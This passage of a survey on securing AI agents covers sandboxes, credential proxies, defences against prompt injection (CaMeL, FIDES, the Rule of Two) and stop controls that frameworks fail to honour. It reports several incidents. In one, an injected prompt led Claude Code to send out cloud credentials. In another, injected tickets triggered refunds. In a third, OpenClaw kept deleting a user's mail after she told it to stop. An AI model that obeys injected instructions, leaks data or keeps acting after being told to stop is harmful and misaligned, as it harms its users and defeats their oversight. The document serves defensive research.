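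An agent can also run outside the virtual machine that confines its programs, as in Cowork. In Cowork's first version, the agent software ran inside the virtual machine too, so the whole product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent software and local tool servers outside and left only code execution inside. The company says moving the agent software had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still confines the code. That is reasonable for the code, but a local tool server now has whatever access the user's computer gives it, like any other installed software.

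In April 2026, Docker launched sandboxes that give each agent session its own microVM, with a private copy of Docker inside so that the agent can build containers safely. Docker lists Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the agents that can run in them. It wrote a new virtual machine monitor because Firecracker runs only on Linux, and many developers use Macs or Windows. Docker says there is "no tradeoff" in speed or compatibility, but it gives no start-up times or memory figures.

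Companies that run agents on their own servers often use Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. Its Agent Sandbox project manages long-running sandboxes, which operators can isolate with gVisor or with Kata Containers, which gives each sandbox its own kernel. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* (last modified in April 2026) shows that an operator can turn on gVisor by adding a single field to the configuration. An operator who omits the field gets the cluster's default, which may be an ordinary container, so users can't tell from the word "sandbox" which boundary is in place.

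Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, went further and put nearly every part of a system in gVisor. They ran three agents, OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent, each in its own sandbox, with more sandboxes for the models, the agents' chat server, a web browser and a code runner. OpenClaw ran as root, the Linux user with full administrative power, but only within its sandbox, where root has no special power over the host. Perot and Chen also used a temporary sandbox to build a browser package they needed but didn't fully trust.

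Perot and Chen admit that the set-up makes little practical sense, but it shows that gVisor can run most of what an agent needs. It also shows a limit of isolation. For simplicity, the demonstration disables authentication and lets the agents join any chat channel that invites them. They warn readers not to use these settings in a real deployment. Separate sandboxes would not stop a stranger in one of those channels from giving the agents instructions.

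Strong isolation can also make an agent harder to supervise. Companies often install monitoring software on employees' computers, but that software couldn't track activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Why configuration decides the result

A sealed sandbox would be useless to Ruth, because a program inside it couldn't receive the quotes or return the comparison. Somebody has to open paths through the boundary, and an attacker who can use those paths doesn't need to break the sandbox's isolation.

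Shared folders are the most common of these paths. If the spreadsheet program can write to a folder on Ruth's laptop, it can damage everything in that folder, no matter how strong the virtual machine around it is. Cowork therefore lets users share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. With coding agents, the risk continues after the session, because a developer may later run the altered code outside the sandbox. Anthropic also warns that a session with write access to some of the agent's own configuration files can leave behind hooks or tool servers that run without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code.

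The boundary also has to be in place before anything untrusted runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project folder run code in Claude Code before the user agreed to trust the folder. The company fixed them by making the agent read a project's settings later.

Network access is harder to judge than folder access, because an approved address may offer functions that the person who approved it didn't know about, including ways to upload data. In Perot and Chen's demonstration, OpenClaw took a screenshot of a website but found that its chat window couldn't display the image, so it uploaded the image to a public hosting service and replied with the link. The screenshot was of gVisor's own website, so no harm came of it, but the agent could have uploaded a confidential document the same way, even with gVisor working correctly.

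In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems without authorization. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes its incidents to a misunderstanding with a testing partner and a misconfiguration that left internet access open. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that one outside tester had made a similar configuration error and another had enabled internet access on purpose. OpenAI (2026) had earlier traced an incident in July to a previously unknown flaw in a service the sandbox was allowed to use.

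Credentials inside the sandbox are a third kind of opening, and the one that matters most for revocation. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine instructions, one to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from Claude's own user, there was little to distinguish it from a legitimate request. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have prevented the theft, by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach and blocking the transfer.

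Perot and Chen's instructions for connecting PicoClaw to GitHub, a site where developers store code, put an access token in a configuration file that the agent's sandbox can read. This is simple and common in demonstrations, but a hijacked agent could copy the token. Claude Code's cloud version keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox. The program inside gets a more limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks each request, for example that the agent is changing only the permitted branch of the code, then attaches the real token and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the sandbox can still misuse the proxy while the session lasts, but can't copy the real token and use it elsewhere.

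Anthropic's experience across its products suggests that custom components are the place to look for mistakes. Its virtual machines, gVisor and system-call filters proved dependable, but a network proxy that the company wrote itself failed. This evidence is limited because it comes from one company and includes only the failures that company has found. Still, it makes sense that software that attackers have probed for years would have fewer easy flaws left than a custom proxy.

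### What destroying a sandbox achieves

Destroying the assistant's sandbox is one of the more reliable ways for Ruth to end its work at once, because it doesn't require the model's cooperation. Agache and colleagues note that killing the Firecracker process is enough to shut down a microVM, which also ends every program inside it.

Ruth has to choose the right command, because stopping an agent in Docker's product leaves its virtual machine in place, along with the installed packages and files, so that work can resume later. According to Docker's *Architecture*, only removing the sandbox deletes the machine and its contents. Removal doesn't undo changes the agent has already made in a folder that Ruth shared with it, although Docker says that afterwards there is "nothing to roll back on your host".

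However, removing the virtual machine doesn't invalidate the tokens or necessarily stop the helper agent, just as quitting the program on her laptop doesn't. The assistant itself may also keep running, because in a product like Cowork the agent software runs outside the virtual machine.

Cowork and Claude Code's cloud version keep Ruth's credentials outside the sandbox to protect them from theft, so deleting the sandbox doesn't delete the credentials. Cowork reduces this problem by giving each virtual machine session its own token, which has fewer permissions and can be revoked without affecting Ruth's own access. Somebody still has to revoke the token, and the revocation has to reach the services that accept it.

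## How can an agent be kept from leaking data it is allowed to read?

Ruth's three suppliers are competing for the same contract, and her assistant has all three quotes. Suppose one supplier's email contains a prompt injection with instructions to send back the other two quotes. The assistant searches the mailbox and sends a reply, both of which Ruth has permitted. The mail service accepts both requests because the assistant's token covers them, so the leak requires no sandbox escape or stolen credential. A defence has to account for where the data came from, where it is going, and whose instructions led the assistant to send it.

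### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three dangerous properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into handing over the data. A mail assistant has them from the start, because strangers can write to the mailbox it reads. Loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click can also send data to an outsider.

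Companies promptly fixed most of the cases Willison collected, usually by closing the route that let data out. But a user who connects tools from several makers can recreate the combination, and no single vendor can prevent that. Willison advises such users to avoid combining the three properties.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

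- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval. A new session starts with an empty context, so what the model read earlier can no longer influence it.

Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant in three ways. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which for Ruth would exclude mail from new suppliers. It could work without private data, which would make it useless to her. Or it could write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Ruth could accept that, although her assistant would have to wait for her to check the draft whenever it wrote to somebody new.

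Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it also covers attacks that change things, while the trifecta covers only data theft. Posting as simonw (2025) in an online discussion of the same article, he soon objected that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input plus the power to change things as "safe", although that pair can do harm without any private data. Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes and that users may confirm warnings blindly. It also expects trouble with background tasks, such as Ruth's meeting preparation, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

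Both frameworks assume that no filter can reliably catch injected instructions. Willison describes good evidence for this from October 2025, when 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. In the original tests, attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and human attackers in a competition defeated all of them.

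### CaMeL and the mail example

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the mail. The privileged model never sees the mail. When the quarantined model produces a summary, the privileged model receives only a name for it, such as "$email-summary-1", and can use that name to have the software display the summary without reading it.

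Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes may get it to return a different one. The assistant would then send the document to the attacker while still following the user's intended plan.

Their system, CaMeL, closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. In an example adapted from Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Ruth asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

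1. The privileged model sees her request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email. The rules always allow this call. The interpreter treats the email as untrusted, because a stranger may have written it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The program accepts only an answer in the form of an email address, so a paragraph of instructions won't pass. The interpreter treats the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
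4. The program calls the function that sends mail. The subject and body come from the privileged model, which has seen only Ruth's request, so they are trusted. The recipient is not, and the rule for this function requires a trusted recipient.

If Ruth's policies list the address as known, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter stops the call and can ask her to approve it. At step 4, this check would stop a message to a false address that an attacker had planted in the email. It would also stop a message to Bob's real address if he had just changed it, because it doesn't distinguish a genuine new address from a false one.

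Unlike a reminder, a supplier's quote contains secret information. To protect it, CaMeL can apply a policy on the content as well. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule against sending anything derived from private data to someone who isn't authorized to read it. This would stop the assistant from sending one supplier's quote to another, even if both suppliers were in Ruth's address book.

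The division could also keep Ruth's mail private from the company that runs the planning model. Reading an email is easier than planning, so a smaller model on her own computer could do the reading.

### What CaMeL costs and what it stops

CaMeL's designers tested it in 2025 on AgentDojo, the framework CAISI also used. Peters-Gill and colleagues have since tested it in systems where one agent passes work to several others, comparing five newer models, from Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

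On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, which covers multi-step professional work in managing industrial equipment, running CaMeL in every agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In the security test, AgentDojo's tools were divided among specialised agents, and each model and set-up ran 949 attacked tasks. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it.

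The effect varied widely between models. CaMeL reduced attack success from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve its result on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks may have been too weak, and the public competition described earlier produced successful attacks on every model tested.

The tests also ran CaMeL without any data policies, which matters more for leaks. They measured whether planted text could add a step to the agent's plan, but not whether it could corrupt a value inside a legitimate step. Without policies, the swap of Bob's address would have gone through. Policies would stop more leaks but would probably also block more useful work than these figures show.

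Most of the lost tasks failed because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. If a supplier's email says that the prices are in a separate file, an ordinary assistant opens the file. A CaMeL assistant can open it only if its program already allowed for that. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, a helper couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the program continued with the wrong data.

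CaMeL's interpreter also makes tracking errors, sometimes leaving a value marked as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite separate work by Garby and colleagues for this fault. Untrusted data can also decide which of two planned steps the program takes, although it can't add a new one.

### When one protected agent instructs another

The remaining 0.2% of attacks all had the same cause, which would affect Ruth's helper agent too. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated it with three agents, each running CaMeL on its own. A coordinating agent had to get information on job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

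The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted, and their plans didn't change. The coordinating agent then put the summary in its instructions to the notification agent. An agent trusts instructions from its user, and the notification agent's user was the coordinating agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the planted text as part of its instructions and added an email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

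The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter refuses to run any call whose instructions depend on a tool's output, and the labels stay attached to the data as it moves. In the paper's tests, this reduced successful attacks to zero. It lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The guarantee covers agents arranged in a tree, where each has a single parent. Extending it to agents that share a memory or write to each other as equals would need further work.

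### FIDES and labels on data

Microsoft's FIDES also hides untrusted text from the planning model, but the model plans as it goes instead of writing a whole program first. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label records whether the source is trusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and when the agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result:

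readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

An email's readers might be its sender and recipients. Supplier A's quote would then have the readers {Ruth, A}, and supplier B's quote would have {Ruth, B}. Only Ruth is on both lists, so only she may read a comparison of the quotes.

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call, using two kinds of rules. An integrity rule allows a consequential action only if trusted text alone led to it. A confidentiality rule allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. The confidentiality rule would stop the assistant from sending the comparison to a supplier, but also from sharing it with Ruth's own colleagues, who weren't on the original emails. Designers could avoid this by enforcing only the integrity rule. Costa and colleagues reason that if trusted text alone led to a message, designers can assume the user meant to share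 its contents.

The integrity rule would soon stop an ordinary agent from working, because once the model has read a single supplier's email, all its later decisions are untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in named variables, as CaMeL does, and leaves trusted parts of the same result visible. If the planning model needs information about the hidden text, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, for example by checking whether an email requests a meeting and accepting only yes or no. An attacker can influence that answer but can't fit an instruction into it, so a policy may let the assistant create the calendar event.

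How safe this is depends on the question. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release. A false "yes" would be enough to leak the draft. They conclude that the system must also check whether the source has the authority to give that answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the results are dated. The table shows the number of successful attacks, after a manual check of AgentDojo's scoring, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

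| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The rules stopped the attacks whether or not the agent used FIDES, but FIDES let the agent complete more tasks under them. Costa and colleagues emphasise that, with the rules on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent. A user who has no protection today would instead notice a drop in task completion, from about 84% for an unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with its rules, averaged over the four environments.

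A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that is now also old, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew to 16 points, and it completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many of the banking failures were intentional, because those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids.

Only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks require the planning model to see data before it can choose its next action, compared with 44% of the banking tasks. Preparing Ruth's meeting is probably closer to the banking tasks, because what the assistant must do depends on what her suppliers and colleagues have written. So the 59% for office work may be too optimistic for her.

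FIDES limits direct flows of data, but an outsider who can see which actions the agent takes may still infer something about the data. An email can also disrupt the agent's task without leaking anything, for instance by getting the quarantined model to return an empty summary.

### Isolating apps from one another

In many assistants, a single model reads the descriptions of all the connected apps and can pass information directly from one app to another. If Ruth adds a travel app from a company she doesn't know, the model processes its text in the same context as her mail. *IsolateGPT* (2024) describes a system that runs each app in isolation. Zhou and Zhang explain that it keeps the apps' contexts separate and controls the messages between them. The travel app could then request a meeting date without seeing the email that contained it.

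*IsolateGPT* reports protection against many security, privacy and safety problems "without loss of functionality". This claim is most plausible for apps that rarely need each other. Ruth's assistant has to move information from her mail to the calendar and the drive, and isolation doesn't show whether the text in a permitted exchange is safe. Boundary laundering happened through such an exchange. Isolation between apps also helps little when one app has the whole trifecta, as a mail app does. *IsolateGPT* suggests that others could build a permission model on top of it.

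### Keeping credentials with an intermediary

Anthropic's proxy for GitHub keeps the real token away from the agent, and researchers have designed more general systems on the same principle. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid two weaknesses of earlier systems. Some needed policies that only a security expert could write, and others relied on a language model to enforce the limits, so they could not guarantee that the limits would hold.

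MiniScope selects OAuth permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. It needs no handwritten policy because some permissions contain others, and it uses a cost model to choose between the remaining options. An intermediary then holds the credentials and handles the agent's requests for that session.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether this method always has a single best answer. If two sets of permissions are each enough for a task and neither contains the other, whoever sets the costs is in effect writing a policy.

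Zhou and Zhang raise a different problem: the plan itself may require more permissions than the task does. To compare quotes for Ruth, an assistant could do the work on her laptop or send the quotes to an outside analysis service. If it proposes the second plan, it will need permission to send them out, and a system that only trims permissions to fit the plan will grant it.

OAuth permissions are also too broad to stop the leak between suppliers, because permission to send mail covers mail to anyone. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which authorizes a specific operation with specific inputs, such as sending one summary to three named colleagues. PAuth derives these limits from the user's request in ordinary language. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that such requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could ask for more than the user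 intended. SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, has the user approve a standardized description of the operation. A custodian holds the credential and carries out only the operation that matches this description.

Common toolkits for building agents don't yet work this way. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited them and found that they let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but by default don't check whether each call is authorized given the values passed to it. They therefore fall short of complete mediation, the old security principle that every action must pass through the check meant to control it.

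These systems are hard to compare with CaMeL or FIDES, since *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no agreed way to evaluate them. It recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### Blocked work and the people who write the rules

CaMeL's designers concede that people have to write and update its policies, and that frequent approval requests wear users down. Willison admires the system but is nervous about this part. After two decades in application security, he still hasn't fully figured out the permission settings of Amazon's cloud. Ruth, who has far less experience, may end up approving the attacker's address along with the rest if her assistant asks her about every new one.

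The results for CaMeL and FIDES suggest that better models will let agents complete more tasks under these protections, since the stronger models lost fewer tasks or made better use of the protected design. But a better model helps only with tasks that the rules permit. It can't complete a banking task that consists of obeying an untrusted file unless somebody relaxes the rule.

Other researchers want software to write more of the rules. MiniScope is one such system. Another is Conseca, which Zhou and Zhang describe as deriving a policy for each task from context that the developer has designated as trusted. Ruth would not have to write the rules herself, but somebody would still have to decide which context to trust.

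Prudentia, by several of the researchers who built FIDES, gives its planning model the policies and the labels on the data, so the model can look for a plan that needs fewer approvals. It also separates the decision to trust a piece of data from the decision to approve an action, which users tend to confuse. When a step is blocked, another system, APPA, continues the work in an isolated branch, with policies that govern how the agent may recover.

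A group of 11 researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere instead considers the added security worth the lost flexibility. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes their view that an agent should be unable to solve arbitrary tasks. Ruth's assistant could follow this approach if it could write to her colleagues but had no way to reach an outsider. It could still read the quotes and prepare Thursday's meeting, but Ruth would answer the suppliers herself.

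## Why can an agent keep acting after a user tells it to stop?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let the agent OpenClaw work on her inbox after telling it to confirm before acting. OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it began deleting her mail in bulk while she sent it messages ordering it to stop. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

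Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had become overconfident after the same workflow worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She gave no technical cause in those posts and didn't say how she stopped the agent once she reached the computer. The OECD's incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but its summary is AI-generated.

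PC Gamer (2026) quotes a reply to Yue on X saying that OpenClaw aborts its work if the user sends only the word "stop", repeated if several tasks are waiting. Yue's screenshots show "do not do that" and longer phrases containing "stop", but never the word alone. The magazine's writer found this odd enough to wonder whether the incident was real. Josh Devon, commenting under the Krebs on Security article, blamed the original instruction, arguing that an agent can treat "confirm before acting" as a suggestion. Devon was also promoting a tool that blocks OpenClaw's actions by fixed rules. The two explanations could both be true, because Devon's is about why the agent started deleting without asking and the reply on X is about why it didn't stop.

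### A stop message and a stop control

If the reply on X is right, the agent software would have recognised the bare word "stop" and ended the work itself, but it passed "do not do that" to the model as more text, even though the two messages looked alike in Yue's chat window.

An agent can keep acting because its model hasn't yet received the user's message to stop. A message sent during a tool call has to wait until the agent software next sends text to the model, and some software may hold it until the whole task is over. The model then interprets the message alongside everything else it has read, including the original instruction to tidy the inbox. It may stop, or it may interpret the message as referring to only one email.

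A stop control acts on the software around the model. It can end the loop of tool calls, close the program or block the next action, regardless of what the model would have written next. Ruth may not be able to tell from her phone whether she is using a stop control or just sending the model a message.

### Six frameworks, tested without a model

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026), an independent researcher, tested how well such controls work in six open-source frameworks, the software that developers use to build agents. The main tests needed no language model because the controls are part of the framework. Khan wrote the smallest program that could show each failure and represented every action by a log entry, which made it possible to see when each action happened and how many times. Each test had a single yes-or-no outcome, which Khan defined before running it.

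The standard had four parts:

- While a run is waiting for approval, none of its actions that need approval takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- Each action takes effect at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes.
- Once the user has seen that a run is cancelled or has timed out, nothing more from it takes effect.

An action takes effect at its commit point, such as the moment when a mail program hands over a message for delivery.

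No framework has a formal specification that guarantees all this, so Khan infers it from the documentation and the names of the controls. LangGraph's documentation, for example, refers to pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole run pauses, not just one branch. Khan therefore describes the failures as a mismatch between what operators are led to expect and what they get, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

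### A parallel action completes while approval is pending

Suppose Ruth's assistant has to ask before it changes the team's budget. In a single step, the model requests both an edit to the budget file and a message telling the suppliers the new figure.

- 10:00:00. The framework pauses the change and asks Ruth to approve it.
- 10:00:01. The message to the suppliers goes out.
- 10:02:00. Ruth rejects the change.

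The budget is unchanged, but the suppliers have a figure that Ruth never approved. This happened in all five implementations that can request approval before an action: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, requests human review only after a tool has run, so it had no approval step to test.

The gate pauses only its own branch of the work, and the framework finishes the other branches of the same step. Ruth couldn't stop them by answering faster, because in Khan's tests the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver her decision.

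Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate, to check that the problem wasn't limited to a few hand-written examples. In all 577 cases where an action ran in the same step as the gate, it took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch. The danger is that a user may assume the gate also holds back actions in the same step.

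### An action repeats when the run resumes

A run may have to wait hours for a person, so the framework saves its progress and resumes it later. LangGraph resumes a run by rerunning the interrupted step from the beginning.

- 10:00. A step emails the suppliers, then asks Ruth to approve a calendar change.
- 10:30. Ruth approves, and the framework starts the step again.
- 10:30. The suppliers receive the same email a second time.

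Both versions of LangGraph repeated the action, as its documentation warns. The Microsoft, OpenAI and LlamaIndex frameworks didn't, because they record the work already done. The repetition is harmless for a search but could be expensive for a payment.

Khan also reported a related fault to LangGraph's developers. If the program crashed while saving its progress, a finished step ran again on some machines but not on others. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated action, and three people or groups have proposed code to fix it.

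### An action lands after cancellation or a timeout

Programs often hand slow work to a separate thread, a line of execution that runs alongside the rest of the program. A framework can stop waiting for a thread without stopping the thread.

- 10:00:00. A tool begins saving Ruth's summary to the shared drive.
- 10:00:02. Ruth cancels, and the agent software reports that the run is cancelled.
- 10:00:05. The summary appears on the drive.

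All five Python frameworks allowed this when the tool ran on such a thread. Three of them were also tested with a tool written so that Python could interrupt it, and all three cancelled it cleanly. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even a tool written in the equivalent way completed its action after cancellation. Whether Ruth's cancel button works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote one tool and in which language, and she can't see either.

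A timeout can fail in the same way, with a clock in place of the user.

- 10:00:00. A tool starts to send an invitation, with a limit of 30 seconds.
- 10:00:30. The software reports a timeout, so Ruth sends the invitation herself.
- 10:00:40. The tool sends it too.

The frameworks differed most on timeouts. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework, actions still took effect after the timeout. However, Python LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan had to add one with ordinary Python methods. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect. The OpenAI framework doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, which is less convenient for developers but avoids misleading them into thinking the timeout would stop the tool.

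| Framework | Parallel action during approval | Repeat on resumption | Action after cancellation | Action after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | No |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes, on a thread | Yes, before it reports the timeout |
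| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Switching to Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes that records each completed piece of work, would not avoid all of these problems. When Khan ran the same tests on it, the recorded work did not repeat, even after a forced restart. But a parallel action still completed while the process was waiting for approval, and actions still took effect after timeouts. Cancellation worked only if the running task regularly reported back to Temporal, because the task learns of the cancellation through those reports. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour and doesn't imply that waiting for approval in one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count it among the mismatches.

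### How often real models trigger the failure

The approval failure can occur only when a model requests a consequential action and a harmless lookup in the same step. Khan first measured how often five models did this, using ten invented tasks, 100 times each. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The other three models almost never did when Khan reached them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. Through other providers, the rate was 8% for Llama 3.3, 2% for a newer version of Gemini, and still zero for a newer version of DeepSeek.

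Khan then connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow, using three of the tasks most likely to cause trouble. The consequential action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. The action went through every time a model requested the combination.

That last result was nearly inevitable, as Khan acknowledges, because the earlier tests had shown what LangGraph does with parallel actions. It also depended on the workflow's design, which put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the branch next to it. If a developer attaches the approval to the consequential action, that action should wait and only the harmless lookup should run early. The 215 failures show that live models can trigger the problem in a workflow with this layout, but not how many real workflows are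 laid out this way.

Evidence from more natural tasks is partly reassuring. Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude working through τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In 71 steps that included a consequential action, neither model added a harmless lookup. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. However, GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 steps that included a consequential action. This is arguably worse than adding a lookup, because approving or rejecting one change doesn't hold back the others.

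The kind of task seems to make a large difference. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that clearly involved two independent changes, such as releasing software and announcing the release, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently, but the frameworks don't force a model to take its actions one at a time.

An attacker can also cause this combination. Khan planted an instruction in a support ticket telling the agent to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside some lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. In all 121 cases, the refund went through while the run was waiting for a person's approval. This workflow had the same layout, so the caution about the 215 failures applies here too.

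Khan found 13 public user reports that confirm some of the failures, mostly in LangGraph. One LlamaIndex user reported that a workflow ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout, although LlamaIndex passed the timeout test. Five reports describe LangGraph mishandling simultaneous approval requests, but nobody reported that an action had gone ahead while they were deciding. Such actions might be rare, or users might not notice them.

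The frameworks' maintainers don't seem to have replied to the paper publicly, but they had already accepted part of the problem. One of LangGraph's maintainers opened a request to handle several pending approvals properly, and that request was still open in July 2026. By then the project had adopted a partial fix for single approvals and closed three related bugs.

### An external gate

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has three choices when an action in one branch needs approval. It can make the other consequential actions in that step wait, which loses much of the benefit of running them in parallel. It can let them go ahead. Or it can send every action through a separate check that has a record of the user's decisions. Framework developers could build such a check themselves, but Khan put it in an independent program, SoundGate, so that it could serve several frameworks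 and keep working when they change.

Before each tool acts, a short piece of code around it contacts the gate and identifies the run and the action. The gate refuses the action if someone has cancelled the run, if the gate has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected it. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it. Otherwise, the gate releases it. The tool carries out the action only after the gate releases it. A thread that survives cancellation can keep computing, but the gate will refuse its actions.

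SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had measured in the six frameworks. In the 1,200 live-model runs, the number of consequential actions that escaped fell from 215 to zero. It also let legitimate work through. In 20 τ-bench conversations with immediate approval, it released all 20 changes that the agent requested and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, which is too short to notice in a conversation of about 38 seconds. If the gate saves each decision to disk to survive a crash, the median rises to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. When the gate is unavailable, the agent can't act at all, which Khan considers the right result for irreversible actions.

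Such a gate is harder to write correctly than it sounds. During development, randomised tests showed that SoundGate could release the same action twice. A formal check of the design showed that a later version could record a rejection for an action it had already released.

SoundGate depends on complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through its gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool acts without permission and SoundGate does not detect it. The connecting code is only 22 lines of Python, but the developer has to find every tool that needs it. Khan shows how Linux can block all network connections from the tools except those to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unchecked. Tools can also act through shared files or other programs on the same computer, and the developer has to restrict those routes separately.

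Somebody also has to specify which actions need approval, because the gate holds individual actions and doesn't freeze the whole run. In Ruth's example, it would stop the message to the suppliers only if somebody had marked that message, as well as the budget change, as needing her consent. A gate that held each deletion would have made it much harder for OpenClaw to disregard Yue's instruction to "confirm before acting", but somebody would have had to set it up beforehand, which a user of a hosted assistant usually can't do.

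SoundGate can't recall an action it has released. It also treats each stage of an action separately, so a user who approves a hold on a customer's card and then rejects the payment still has to cancel the hold.

### Why the protocols only ask

When the work happens on another company's computer, the agent software can only send a request to stop it. The two main agent protocols let the receiving side decide whether and when to stop.

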